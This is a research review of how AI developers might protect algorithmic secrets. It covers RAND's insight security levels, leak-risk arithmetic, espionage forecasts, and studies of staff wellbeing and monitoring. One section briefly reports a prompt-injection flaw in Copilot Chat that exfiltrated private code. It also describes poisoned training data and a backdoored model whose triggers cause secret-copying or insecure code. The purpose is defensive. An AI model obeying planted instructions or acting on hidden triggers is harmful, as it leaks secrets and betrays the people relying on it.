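The study extends a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of protection for a model's weights. To adapt those levels to ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews and searched the literature for known attacks and defences.

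The experts used worksheets to mark which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. The researchers added up the yes-or-no answers and converted the totals to a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores and adjusted any level that looked too weak or too strong.

A high score on this scale means that many experts thought an attack feasible. It does not measure how often the attack happens or how much damage it does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give real incidents as examples, but they tested none of the defences. Readers also cannot check the ratings, because the appendix cited for the full scores deals only with compartmentalisation.

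The panel also had far more experience of security than of research. It included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in attacks through personal contact and three in hardware, but only one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist. The study is therefore better evidence about what attackers can do than about how much the defences would burden a research team.

### Why the experts worried most about people

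The study lists 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission, in nine categories that run from software flaws and stolen passwords to burglary and tampered equipment. Thirty-eight of them come from the earlier report on weights. The six new ones are:

- elicitation in conversation;
- former employees who take their knowledge with them;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it;
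- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- altering a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away.

Most of these would be impractical ways to steal a 140-gigabyte weights file, but any of them could convey a ratio or a few lines of pseudocode.

Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through personal contact, as the most serious threat. Researchers may reveal a technical detail without recognising that it is secret, especially at a conference where everyone is discussing methods. Software that flags suspicious file transfers cannot detect secrets shared in conversation.

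The experts judged that even the weakest class of attacker could learn ideas from former employees or trick staff into giving access. A company that prepared only for professional spies would still be vulnerable to these simpler methods.

One of the new routes, capturing sensitive information by sight, has been tested experimentally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which testers tried this at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The success rate for algorithmic insights is probably lower, because a training method is harder to take in at a glance than a password or a customer list.

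### The five levels and their cost

Each insight security level includes everything in the levels below it. A company can choose different levels for its ideas and its weights. For example, if it thinks spies are mainly after its weights, it might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for its ideas.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Effect on daily research |
|---|---|---|---|
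| ISL1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that mention insights, intrusion detection, test models off the public internet | Almost none |
| ISL2 | One professional with some weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices and channels, security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Researchers have to ask for another team's results |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with some months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels, background checks, software that flags unusual behaviour | No personal devices or USB drives, limits on copying and screenshots, clear desks, spot checks |
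| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and state support | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, soundproof rooms | Remote work only from approved offices, travel approval, disclosure of personal relationships, searches on the way out |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and state support | Isolated buildings, government-style clearance, separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work, one top-level compartment per person, possibly living on site |

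Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice for any company with secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have them. At level 2, need-to-know sharing depends on managers remembering to apply it. At level 3, the company puts the boundaries in writing. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of named members and its own confidentiality agreement, and the computer systems block anyone not on the list. Defence contractors already work roughly this way.

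Levels 4 and 5 would change researchers' working lives. At level 4, staff need a review before they publish or post about a sensitive subject. The company may also give each group a slightly different version of a recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the group that leaked it. Because the alterations are arbitrary, they also help investigators distinguish copying from rediscovery. But an altered detail may be a wrong setting, which could waste a colleague's experiments.

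At level 5, only people with clearance from a single country may see the most sensitive insights, which would take foreign nationals off that work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each person to one compartment is especially hard on AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas. They also expect that a company would need government help, and possibly years, to build the facilities and vet the staff. They don't estimate how much any level would slow research, which is what a company would most want to know before choosing one.

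The lists include many measures for watching employees but, apart from whistleblower protection at level 2, very few for supporting them. No level includes wellbeing support, even though disgruntled employees are among the attackers that level 3 should stop. Level 4 requires staff in sensitive roles to take holidays, but this is so that a stand-in can notice any misuse. The RAND experts were not in a position to judge whether monitoring reduces leaks, which is a question for workplace studies.

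### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request at an invented company called FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a recipe for producing equally capable models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data before she decides what to collect next.

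With no protection, a researcher messages a colleague, who pastes the entire recipe for a technique into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. Nobody records who has a copy, and an intruder who gets into any one of those employees' accounts has the recipe.

At level 1, the message goes through a company system with secure logins and records. Dr. Chen can still read all of the training team's files, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password.

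At level 2, she can't open the files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency changes with the data. An intruder in her account would find the summary but not the recipe.

Level 3 adds codewords, ALPINE for the training compartment and SUMMIT for hers. The owner of ALPINE approves the request, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a channel that logs every transfer, and the system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before.

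At level 4, two ALPINE staff have to approve the request. The summary carries a marker unique to its recipient. The transfer system decrypts the summary with ALPINE's key and re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's. If Dr. Chen uses the summary in her own document, her computer applies the same restrictions to that document.

At level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who are allowed to handle requests but not technical material. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the answer inside their own building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a removable drive to a fixed handover point.

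What Dr. Chen learns changes most at level 2, where she gets an answer to her question instead of the whole recipe. This takes two extra conversations. From level 3 upwards, she receives much the same summary, and the additional effort goes into protecting it in transit and tracing it afterwards.

The example ends when she has her answer, but research questions often lead to others. If the summary shows that efficiency falls when the data contains more computer code, she will want to know why, and at level 5 finding out requires another review and another drive. The summary's author may also leave out a detail that matters to her because the author doesn't know her project. The laser builders Collins studied had the same difficulty.

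A summary can also be valuable by itself. The Chinchilla rule was about how much data to use, so a note on how efficiency depends on data might be exactly what a competitor wants. The person writing the note has to recognise its value without knowing everything the competitor already has.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows why the experts agreed on compartmentalisation as the foundation. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often researchers leak. Suppose that each person who knows a recipe has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, and that one person's leak has no effect on anyone else's. If n people know the recipe, then

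chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995^n

This comes to 63% for 200 people and 10% for 20. Telling fewer people is therefore a strong defence, provided that 20 people can do the work.

If the recipe is divided into four parts, with 50 people assigned to each, the chance that a particular part leaks is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. If a rival needs all four parts, the risk of losing the whole recipe falls from 63% to 0.22^4, or about 0.2%, even though as many people work on it as before and each is just as likely to talk.

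The result is very sensitive to its assumptions:

| Arrangement | Chance of a damaging leak in one year |
|---|---|
| 200 people know the whole recipe | 63% |
| 20 people know the whole recipe | 10% |
| Four parts, 50 people each, and a rival needs all four | 0.2% |
| The same, plus five managers who know everything | 2.7% |
| The same four parts without the managers, but a rival can work out any one missing part | 3.6% |
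| Four parts, one of which is valuable alone | 22% |
| Four parts, each valuable alone | 63% |

Somebody has to know enough to put the four teams' parts of the recipe together, and five managers who know the whole recipe add more than ten times the risk that remains after dividing it. Leaks may also have a common cause. An intruder in a messaging system that all four teams use could collect every part at once, and so could a former employee who had worked on each part in turn. If such an event has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the total risk for that year is at least 5%, however carefully the four teams behave.

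A part may also be useful without the rest. If each of the four parts is valuable alone, dividing the recipe reduces how much a single leak reveals, but not the chance of a damaging leak. This is probably the more common difficulty in AI research, where a better optimiser or a cleaner dataset can improve a model without the other parts of the recipe.

The protection also weakens over time. If the recipe stays valuable for two years, the chance that all four parts leak rises from 0.2% to 2.4%, and over five years it reaches 26%. Dividing a recipe therefore works best for methods that go out of date quickly. The calculation assumes that all the leaked parts reach the same rival. If they went to four different companies, each would have only a quarter of the recipe.

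Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not offer a calculation of this kind, but their higher levels make it less likely that a single failure will expose several parts, through separate encryption keys, separate suppliers and a rule of one compartment per person. The levels cannot make a part worthless on its own. That depends on where the company draws the boundaries and whether the method divides naturally into parts.

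### AI assistants that can read everything

An internal coding assistant is most helpful when it can search all of a company's code, but this access can undo the separation between compartments. At level 2, Dr. Chen might put her question to the assistant instead of to her manager. If the assistant can read the training team's files, its answer may include settings the head of that team would have withheld. She has done nothing unusual, so the log shows ordinary use of an approved tool.

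If the assistant looks up files when someone asks a question, the company can limit each search to the files that person may open. If the company has trained the assistant on restricted documents, the information is in its weights, and checking file permissions won't reliably keep it out of answers. It is safer to leave such documents out of the training data or to restrict the assistant to people who may read them. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend that a company review any use of insights as training data and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary.

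Outsiders may be able to exploit the same access. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, that let an attacker extract code and passwords from private projects by planting instructions for the assistant to follow. Security staff at leading AI companies also told the RAND team that they worry about tampered training data, which an attacker could use to give a model a hidden behaviour, such as copying secrets to a less protected place when a certain phrase appears in its input. Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code only when its instructions mentioned a particular year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite no real theft by this method.

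At level 4, developers who work with sensitive insights may not use assistants that send data to an outside vendor. That rule would not stop an assistant running on the company's own machines from connecting the company's compartments. As AI agents take over more experimental work, they will need access to more of the recipe, and a company that limits each employee to one part could give all four parts to the same agent. Such an agent would be the kind of common cause that makes the 0.2% calculated above meaningless.

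### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, compartmentalisation and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical security. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms or shielding against electronic eavesdropping were necessary or worth the money. Most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential against a foreign state.

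Each group may have been right about the attackers it knew. A criminal gang can usually find an easier way in than measuring a window's vibrations, but an intelligence agency may try it if easier methods fail. The disagreement matters only to a company that expects a serious attempt by a state, and the study doesn't estimate how many companies should expect one.

Measures that would hurt productivity were more controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two sides mostly agreed on the facts, including that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether the benefit would justify the lost productivity at a particular company. A larger panel of security experts would not settle this, because it depends on how much the research would slow down and how long the ideas would stay valuable. The study reports no experiment on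 this question, but a company could get part of the answer by dividing one project into compartments, leaving a similar one open and comparing their progress.

### A forecast for 2027

Other writers have tried to predict what AI companies will do. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a race between an American and a Chinese company to automate AI research. Its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), extended RAND's security levels for weights to algorithmic secrets more than a year before RAND published its own version.

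Dean defines a company as reaching a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes of the past month's ideas. One kilobyte is about 170 words. A thief of model weights would have to move about 2 terabytes. Dean says this is around a million times more, but by his own figures it is two billion.

He estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its insights, and that the number would grow to about 2,000 through 2026. He expected office and staff security to change little during that time. In his forecast for 2027, after China steals the weights of a leading American model, the government steps in and AI takes over much of the research. The company can then reduce access to 200 people, and to about 100 by the end of the year. Protection against the strongest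 attackers comes only in 2028.

Dean also assumed that roughly 0.5% of the American staff with access were already passing secrets to the other side, a rate he based on known spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The calculation above also used 0.5%, but as each person's chance of starting to leak within a year. At Dean's rate, 1,000 people would include about five informants. A group of 200 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 100 would have a 39% chance. Cutting access lowers the risk, but even the smallest group in his forecast could easily include a spy.

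Many of Dean's predicted dates have not yet arrived. AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The lockdown he predicts depends partly on AI taking over research, so slower progress would tend to delay it. It is hard to say whether he was right about staff security in 2026, because companies do not publish how many people can see their most valuable methods.

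### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay he wrote after OpenAI dismissed him, that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams, and that an outsider could learn a good deal at a San Francisco party. Much of his evidence is what people had told him.

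He still thought that companies could protect the secrets. Many employees may need the general idea behind a breakthrough, he argued, but probably only dozens need the details that make it work. A company could vet those people and monitor them closely. The drop from 63% to 10% in the calculation follows the same reasoning. But sometimes, as with the Chinchilla rule, one sentence can give away both the general idea and the details that make it work.

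Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models, as an example of success in keeping secrets. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms survive. This suggests that companies can protect even secrets small enough to pass on in conversation. But he gives no count of leaks from trading firms, and a firm that had lost its advantage this way would have little reason to say so.

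He also answered the objection that security slows research. A 10% slowdown might hurt one company in competition with its neighbours, he wrote, but the country as a whole would do better to keep 90% of its progress to itself than to have all of it stolen. The argument compares two extremes. If a slowdown takes a share s of a year's progress and a share L of the rest still leaks, then

progress kept secret = (1 − s) × (1 − L)

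Security measures that slow research by 10% and stop every leak are worthwhile only if more than 10% of progress would otherwise have leaked. If they stop half the leaks, the threshold rises to about 18%. Aschenbrenner believed that close to 100% of progress would leak, in which case even clumsy measures would be worthwhile. Someone who thinks that rivals learn mostly from publications and their own experiments would estimate a much lower share.

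The 24 months ended in mid-2026. No public evidence shows that China gained a decisive breakthrough from a leak in that time. Ding's thefts from Google predate the essay, and DeepSeek could have developed R1 from public information. But successful espionage may go undetected, so the lack of evidence does not refute the prediction. Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag by an average of only seven months. Leaks could explain the smaller gap, but so could good research at Chinese laboratories.

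The record so far suggests that ideas have been easier to steal than model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, reports that at least two leading companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and says there are likely many more cases. It also warns that inspecting only a company's products would be misleading if the company protects them well but protects its trade secrets badly.

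### How developed the field is

Dean, Aschenbrenner and the RAND team all want fewer people to hold complete knowledge, and think that stopping a determined state would probably take government help. Their opinions are not independent, because Dean and Aschenbrenner both drew on RAND's earlier report about model weights, and the new RAND study cites Dean. None of them had data on how many leaks a given measure prevents.

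Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, concluded that "the field of securing algorithmic secrets remains significantly underdeveloped", though they did not survey the field. They were discussing only the filters that remove harmful material from training data. An attacker who knows how a filter works can write material that passes through it, so a company has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep the method secret. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different stages of the filter to different teams, but note that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

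In the ranking of security priorities by Gekker and colleagues, none of the top ten was specifically about algorithmic insights. One was a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. The fourth-ranked priority, hardware that keeps data protected while a program is using it, would cover weights, code and data, but it would not stop someone from revealing an idea in conversation. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, and three of them also wrote the RAND study of insights, so they probably knew about the problem. Insights may be missing from the top ten because it is easier to propose a project for protecting a file than one for protecting an idea.

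## Studies of workplace culture, wellbeing and monitoring

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed that AI developers, chip makers and regulators support their staff much more than RAND's levels of protection call for. Managers would take an interest in their staff's health, money troubles and workload, and colleagues would learn to notice when someone is struggling. A report about a colleague would usually lead to help and rarely to an investigation. The proposal keeps technical controls but warns that heavy monitoring damages trust.

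Such a policy could reduce leaks in four ways:

- Less grievance: an employee who feels fairly treated has less reason to take revenge or look for a buyer.
- Less stress: people who are tired or rushed may break security rules or talk carelessly.
- Earlier warning: people who trust their managers may admit a mistake, or mention a worry about a colleague, before any harm is done.
- Lasting obligation: people who leave on good terms may go on keeping the company's secrets.

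Each kind of leak needs its own evidence, because a company might reduce careless disclosures and still lose its best method when a satisfied employee leaves for a better offer.

### Whether error causes more incidents than malice

Supporters of the proposal argue that insiders cause more incidents by mistake than on purpose, so helping staff should prevent more harm than looking for malicious insiders. They base this on the telecommunications company Verizon's yearly analysis of data breaches. The 2022 edition covered 5,212 confirmed breaches and attributed 14% of them to mistakes alone, according to Tech Newsday's *Human error tops causes of data breaches, says Verizon report* (2022). Information Security Buzz gives the share as 13%.

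Verizon's *2022 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2022) mentions 4,250 breaches that involved neither error nor misuse (the deliberate abuse of legitimate access). If these belong to the same 5,212, the other 962 (18%) involved one or the other. Subtracting the 13 or 14% for error leaves about 5% for misuse, so mistakes would outnumber misuse by between two and three to one. This is a rough estimate, because some breaches may have involved both.

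The claim therefore holds for data breaches in general, but we can infer little from it about leaks of ideas. Information Security Buzz notes that misconfigured cloud storage heavily influenced the figure for error. Leaving a customer database open to the internet is very different from making an unguarded remark at a conference, which nobody would have recorded as a breach. Verizon's better-known figure, that 82% of breaches involved a "human element", is even less relevant because it includes stolen passwords and phishing (messages that trick people into giving access).

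Incident counts also don't measure how much damage each incident does. Even if mistakes are three times as common as deliberate leaks, deliberate leaks do more total harm if the average one is more than three times as damaging as the average mistake. That is quite likely, since a thief can choose what to take. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence agency, can do the most harm.

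### Support and grievance

Advocates of supporting employees most often cite *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insider threats for many years. The study examines perceived organisational support, the extent to which employees believe that their employer values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly.

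The researchers began with three known cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders. Using public sources, they scored each insider from −2 to +2 on support, engagement with the job and connection to colleagues. Support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, and the researchers used them only to decide what to ask about next.

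They then surveyed members of a group in which insider-threat specialists from different organisations share information. They received 23 usable answers, one per organisation. Each respondent estimated how supported and how fairly treated the organisation's employees felt, and how often employees committed cyber-related theft or sabotage. The researchers averaged the answers on five-point scales and fitted a straight line to each relationship:

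| Compared with the frequency of misbehaviour | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived organisational support | −1.04 | −2.71 to −0.41 |
| Perceived fairness | −0.35 | −0.78 to −0.12 |

An organisation that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misbehaviour. That would be a large effect if support were the cause, but the interval is wide enough that the true slope could be less than half as steep.

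The same person supplied both ratings for each organisation, so a pessimistic security officer might report low morale and frequent theft while an optimistic one reported the opposite, even if their workplaces were identical. Frequent theft could also make a company treat its staff with more suspicion, so low support may be a result of theft rather than a cause. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Moore and colleagues say that the results cannot be generalised to other organisations and do not show cause.

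The same report contains a simulation that is easy to mistake for evidence. It describes an organisation of about 1,000 people, of whom about 150 are disgruntled at any time. Each year 0.2% of the disgruntled cause an incident, so

150 × 0.002 × 20 years = 6 incidents

In the simulation, the number of incidents fell by half when employees became dissatisfied half as fast and recovered their satisfaction 50% faster. But the model assumes that every attacker is a disgruntled employee, so making people happier is bound to reduce attacks, and the result doesn't test whether that assumption is right.

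The group has continued to argue for what it now calls positive deterrence. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes a second survey of the same information-sharing group, published in 2021. The specialists worried that relying too much on controls could harm productivity, trust, employees' rights and the retention of good staff. The article concludes that the evidence is strong enough for organisations to adopt supportive practices now. Many of those practices, such as fair pay and regular feedback, are worth having anyway, so a company risks little by following the advice. But a survey of specialists' concerns adds little evidence about leaks beyond the 23 answers from 2016.

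### Crises and grievances among spies

Americans caught spying are probably the best-documented group of people who deliberately betrayed an employer's secrets. Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff compiled a database of 150 of them for the US Defense Department, covering 1947 to 2001. Money was the most common motive, and most of the spies had volunteered rather than been recruited. Some were angry with their employer, and some had recently gone through a crisis such as a divorce or bereavement.

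In the 1980s, American intelligence agencies interviewed about 30 imprisoned spies for a study called Project Slammer. Its 1990 interim report describes people who thought of themselves as special, found their situation unsatisfactory and saw no easier way out of it than espionage.

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* similarly argues, drawing on later work by Shaw and Sellers, that most insiders who do harm start out loyal and turn against their employer under personal or professional stress, particularly if the employer responds badly. On this view, a manager has a chance to step in after the stress begins and before the insider does harm.

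This research is limited because it looks back only at people who spied. Many people who never betray anyone also get divorced or resent their boss, so a researcher would have to compare spies with similar colleagues who did not spy to know whether a crisis raises the risk. Even if it does, knowing who has had a crisis might be of little use for identifying leakers. Suppose that 30% of leakers had a serious crisis in the year before they leaked, against 10% of other staff. In a company of 3,000 people with three leakers, about 300 people would have had a crisis, and only about one of them would be a leaker, even though people who had a crisis would be nearly four times as likely to leak as their colleagues.

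This is a good reason to offer help to everyone in difficulty, but not to investigate them. Offering help may prevent a leak in rare cases, and it helps people who need it either way.

The records also describe only spies who were caught. A calm, well-paid agent who never quarrelled with anyone would have been harder to find, so the known cases may exaggerate the role of visible distress. Most of them worked for the armed forces or the government during the Cold War and could not take what they knew to a better-paid job with a rival employer.

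### Stress and broken rules

The evidence on stress is better because rule-breaking is common enough to measure. In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote workers to report their stress and their compliance with security policies over ten working days. In that time, 67% reported breaking a rule at least once, and the average was one breach for every 20 tasks.

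In 85% of cases where employees knowingly broke a rule, they said they did it to do their own job better, to get something they needed, or to help someone else finish their work. In 3%, they admitted wanting to cause harm. People were substantially more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed. Family demands, worries about losing their jobs and the security policies all contributed to this stress. The policies did so especially when people thought the rules would slow them down or felt constantly watched.

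A strength of the study is that it follows the same people from day to day, so a careless personality can't explain why someone breaks more rules on some days than others. A tight deadline could, however, because it causes stress and also gives people a reason to take shortcuts. The data are self-reported, so they miss breaches that employees did not notice, and few people would admit to malice even in a confidential survey. Breaking a security policy also doesn't always mean losing a secret, and most of these breaches probably did no damage.

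Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, found that staff at two high-tech organisations often broke or bent confidentiality rules when following them would have disrupted their work. *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an earlier study of two technology firms in which salespeople had to check with the legal department before telling customers about future products. One said it was easier to ask for forgiveness than permission, so he would disclose whatever helped him make a sale and plead ignorance afterwards.

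An AI researcher under pressure would face similar temptations. In RAND's example of level 2 protection, Dr. Chen gets a summary from another team after two extra conversations. If those take an hour, she will probably follow the procedure. If they take a week and her training run starts tomorrow, she may ask a friend on the other team to send her the file. A faster approval process might remove that temptation, but a wellbeing programme would not. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a company where each department had someone with technical knowledge and legal training who could quickly decide whether a request for secret information was legitimate.

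### Colleagues who notice something

Trust may lead to early warnings, because colleagues notice things that software cannot detect. They may know that someone is drinking heavily, has been getting unusual attention from a stranger at conferences, or has started asking about projects outside their own work. People hesitate to report such things if they expect the report to ruin a colleague's career.

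There is very little direct evidence that more trust leads to more reports, or that the reports prevent leaks. Palmquist's *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret* summarises research by Robertson, Hannah and Lautsch that links trust in leaders to employees' willingness to follow secrecy rules, but reporting a friend is a bigger step than following a rule oneself. Two of the three insiders in the cases that Moore and colleagues scored had not fallen out with their colleagues, so the people who worked beside them may have seen nothing to report.

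Trust between colleagues can also help secrets spread. In Posey and Shoss's study, employees committed about 18% of the policy violations because they wanted to help a co-worker. A friendly team may therefore report more worries but also share more passwords. An outsider can exploit the same goodwill by pretending to be a colleague in a hurry.

Some versions of the wellbeing proposal also recommend combining personnel records with computer monitoring, so that an employee who had missed a promotion or received a poor review would get closer scrutiny. This may make the software more accurate, but it undermines the rest of the proposal, because few people will tell a manager about debt or depression if they think it might go into a risk score. A company that wants both this monitoring and open disclosure would have to stop the security team from seeing what employees say when they ask for help,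 except where there is a specific sign of danger.

### Obligation and restricted access

An employer can enforce a contract against a former employee only through a court, so much depends on whether people feel bound to keep a secret. For *Should I Keep a Secret?* (2005), the management researcher David Hannah studied this feeling by interviewing 111 employees at two American high-tech companies, a start-up with about 125 employees and a global corporation with more than 70,000.

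He distinguished between two kinds of rule. Access restrictions keep people away from secret information, for instance by closing off parts of a building or limiting who may copy a document. Handling procedures tell people who already have the information what they may do with it. Employees who were more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect the company's secrets, while those who were more familiar with the handling procedures felt more obliged. Both relationships varied with how strictly employees thought the company enforced its rules.

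Hannah's explanation in MIT Sloan Management Review is that a restriction signals distrust, while a handling procedure implies that the company trusts the employee with something valuable. Other explanations also fit. For example, the people who know most about access restrictions may be those the company has often refused access, and they may already have resented it. The study measured a feeling at one point in time, not whether anyone leaked.

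If Hannah is right, the finding is awkward for AI companies, because the security experts whom RAND consulted regard compartmentalisation as the foundation of protecting ideas. It does not make restricting access a mistake, however. In the earlier illustrative calculation, cutting the number of people who know a recipe from 200 to 20 reduced the yearly chance of a leak from 63% to 10%. Each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking. For the restriction to be useless, it would have to make each of the remaining 20 people about ten times as likely to leak:

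1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A weaker sense of obligation is unlikely to have such a large effect. It matters more for restrictions that keep few people out but annoy everyone. Hannah suggests managers explain why each restriction exists and point out how much sensitive information the employee can access.

Leaders also have to follow the rules. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a company that told its staff to keep certain information confidential. The staff then read the same information in a *Fortune* interview with the chief executive, and wondered why they should bother to protect it. An AI company could have the same problem if its chief executive gives technical hints at an online meetup.

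Hannah believes that the sense of obligation usually continues after people leave, and recommends reminding them of it gently at the exit interview. But people who feel this obligation will protect only what they recognise as secret. In *An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share*, Hannah (2007) used interviews with employees at two high-tech companies to study what people do with a former employer's secrets in a new job. According to a longer abstract of the study, newcomers first decide whether the information is a trade secret. A researcher could therefore tell new colleagues that a popular method doesn't work and still believe they had kept their old employer's secrets. Hannah observes that many employees share this kind of negative information more readily than positive information.

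In a survey by the security company Symantec, however, half of the employees admitted to keeping confidential data after leaving a company, and 40% planned to use it in their new job, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Reality of Trade Secret Protection* (2019). Symantec sold products to prevent this, and "confidential data" could mean anything from source code to a list of contacts. Still, the figures suggest that employees' sense of obligation is not enough by itself to prevent leaks.

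### What it is like to keep a secret at work

Secrecy affects the people who keep the secrets, and this may change how well they keep them. In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) investigated these effects in seven studies with 12,211 participants. They expected secrecy to cause stress, because people who cannot talk freely about their work are cut off from others, but also to give the work more meaning, because access to a secret makes people feel important.

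In the first study, 592 full-time employees in the United States and Britain described 3,046 secrets they were keeping or had once kept for their employers. The subjects included layoffs, finances, products and current projects. The researchers compared current secrets with former ones to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. Current secrets scored 0.14 points higher on isolation and 0.19 points higher on status. Both effects are small compared with the standard deviations of the answers, which were 1.48 for isolation and 1.31 for status.

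A week later, 496 of the same people reported how stressful and meaningful they found each secret. Secrets that made people feel isolated tended to be more stressful, and those that gave them status tended to be more meaningful. Current secrets were not consistently more stressful or more meaningful than former ones.

*Office Confidential* (Harrison, 2024) describes another of the studies, a survey of more than 8,000 American federal employees. Those whose jobs required secrecy reported more stress but also more meaning in their work, and secrecy had no overall link with job satisfaction. Keeping secrets from colleagues as well as outsiders was more isolating than keeping them only from outsiders.

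This last result is directly relevant to compartmentalisation, which works by creating secrets between colleagues. At RAND's highest level, Dr. Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Halevy suggests giving people who share a secret more time together, so that they have someone to talk to. A codeworded team could do this without widening access.

None of these studies measured whether people gave their secrets away, so the link to leakage is a guess. Isolation might tempt a researcher to confide in a sympathetic stranger, a temptation that elicitation exploits. Status could either prevent or encourage leaks. People have a reason to guard a secret that makes them special, but they also have a reason to hint at it, because others can admire them for it only if they know it exists.

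### Why accurate monitoring still flags mostly innocent people

Monitoring software flags behaviour that might precede a leak, such as unusual file access or logins at odd hours. Its main difficulty is that deliberate leakers are rare. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, three of whom are deliberately leaking secrets, and its software flags 90% of the leakers and 1% of everyone else, which would be excellent performance.

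| | Number of staff | Share flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Other staff | 2,997 | 1% | 30.0 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 32.7 |

The software flags about 33 people, of whom about three are leakers. A flagged employee therefore has about an 8% chance of being a leaker, and a manager who treats every flag as proof will wrongly accuse about eleven of every twelve people flagged. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

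Three leakers is not too low a number for the example, because at the rate in the CERT simulation (six incidents in 20 years among 1,000 people), a company of this size would have about one a year. If the software reassesses everyone each month and raises 30 false alarms each time, the security team would have 360 to deal with in a year.

A second check that is as accurate as the first but makes independent mistakes would clear nearly all of the 30 innocent people and still flag about 2.4 of the 2.7 leakers. In practice, though, the mistakes are rarely independent. An engineer facing a deadline may work late, download many files and snap at colleagues, and so look suspicious to both the software and the manager.

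How a company uses the flags matters as much as their accuracy. A list of 33 people is far shorter than one of 3,000 and is a reasonable starting point for a quiet review of the logs, but it would be a disastrous basis for suspending people. If the company responds first with a conversation about workload, a false alarm does little harm and may even do some good.

### Whether monitoring deters leaks or provokes them

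The base-rate calculation treats monitoring only as a way to find leakers. Defenders of monitoring reply that it also deters leaks, and there is good evidence that it deters theft. *Cleaning House* examined 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that introduced software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not have it yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest ones left.

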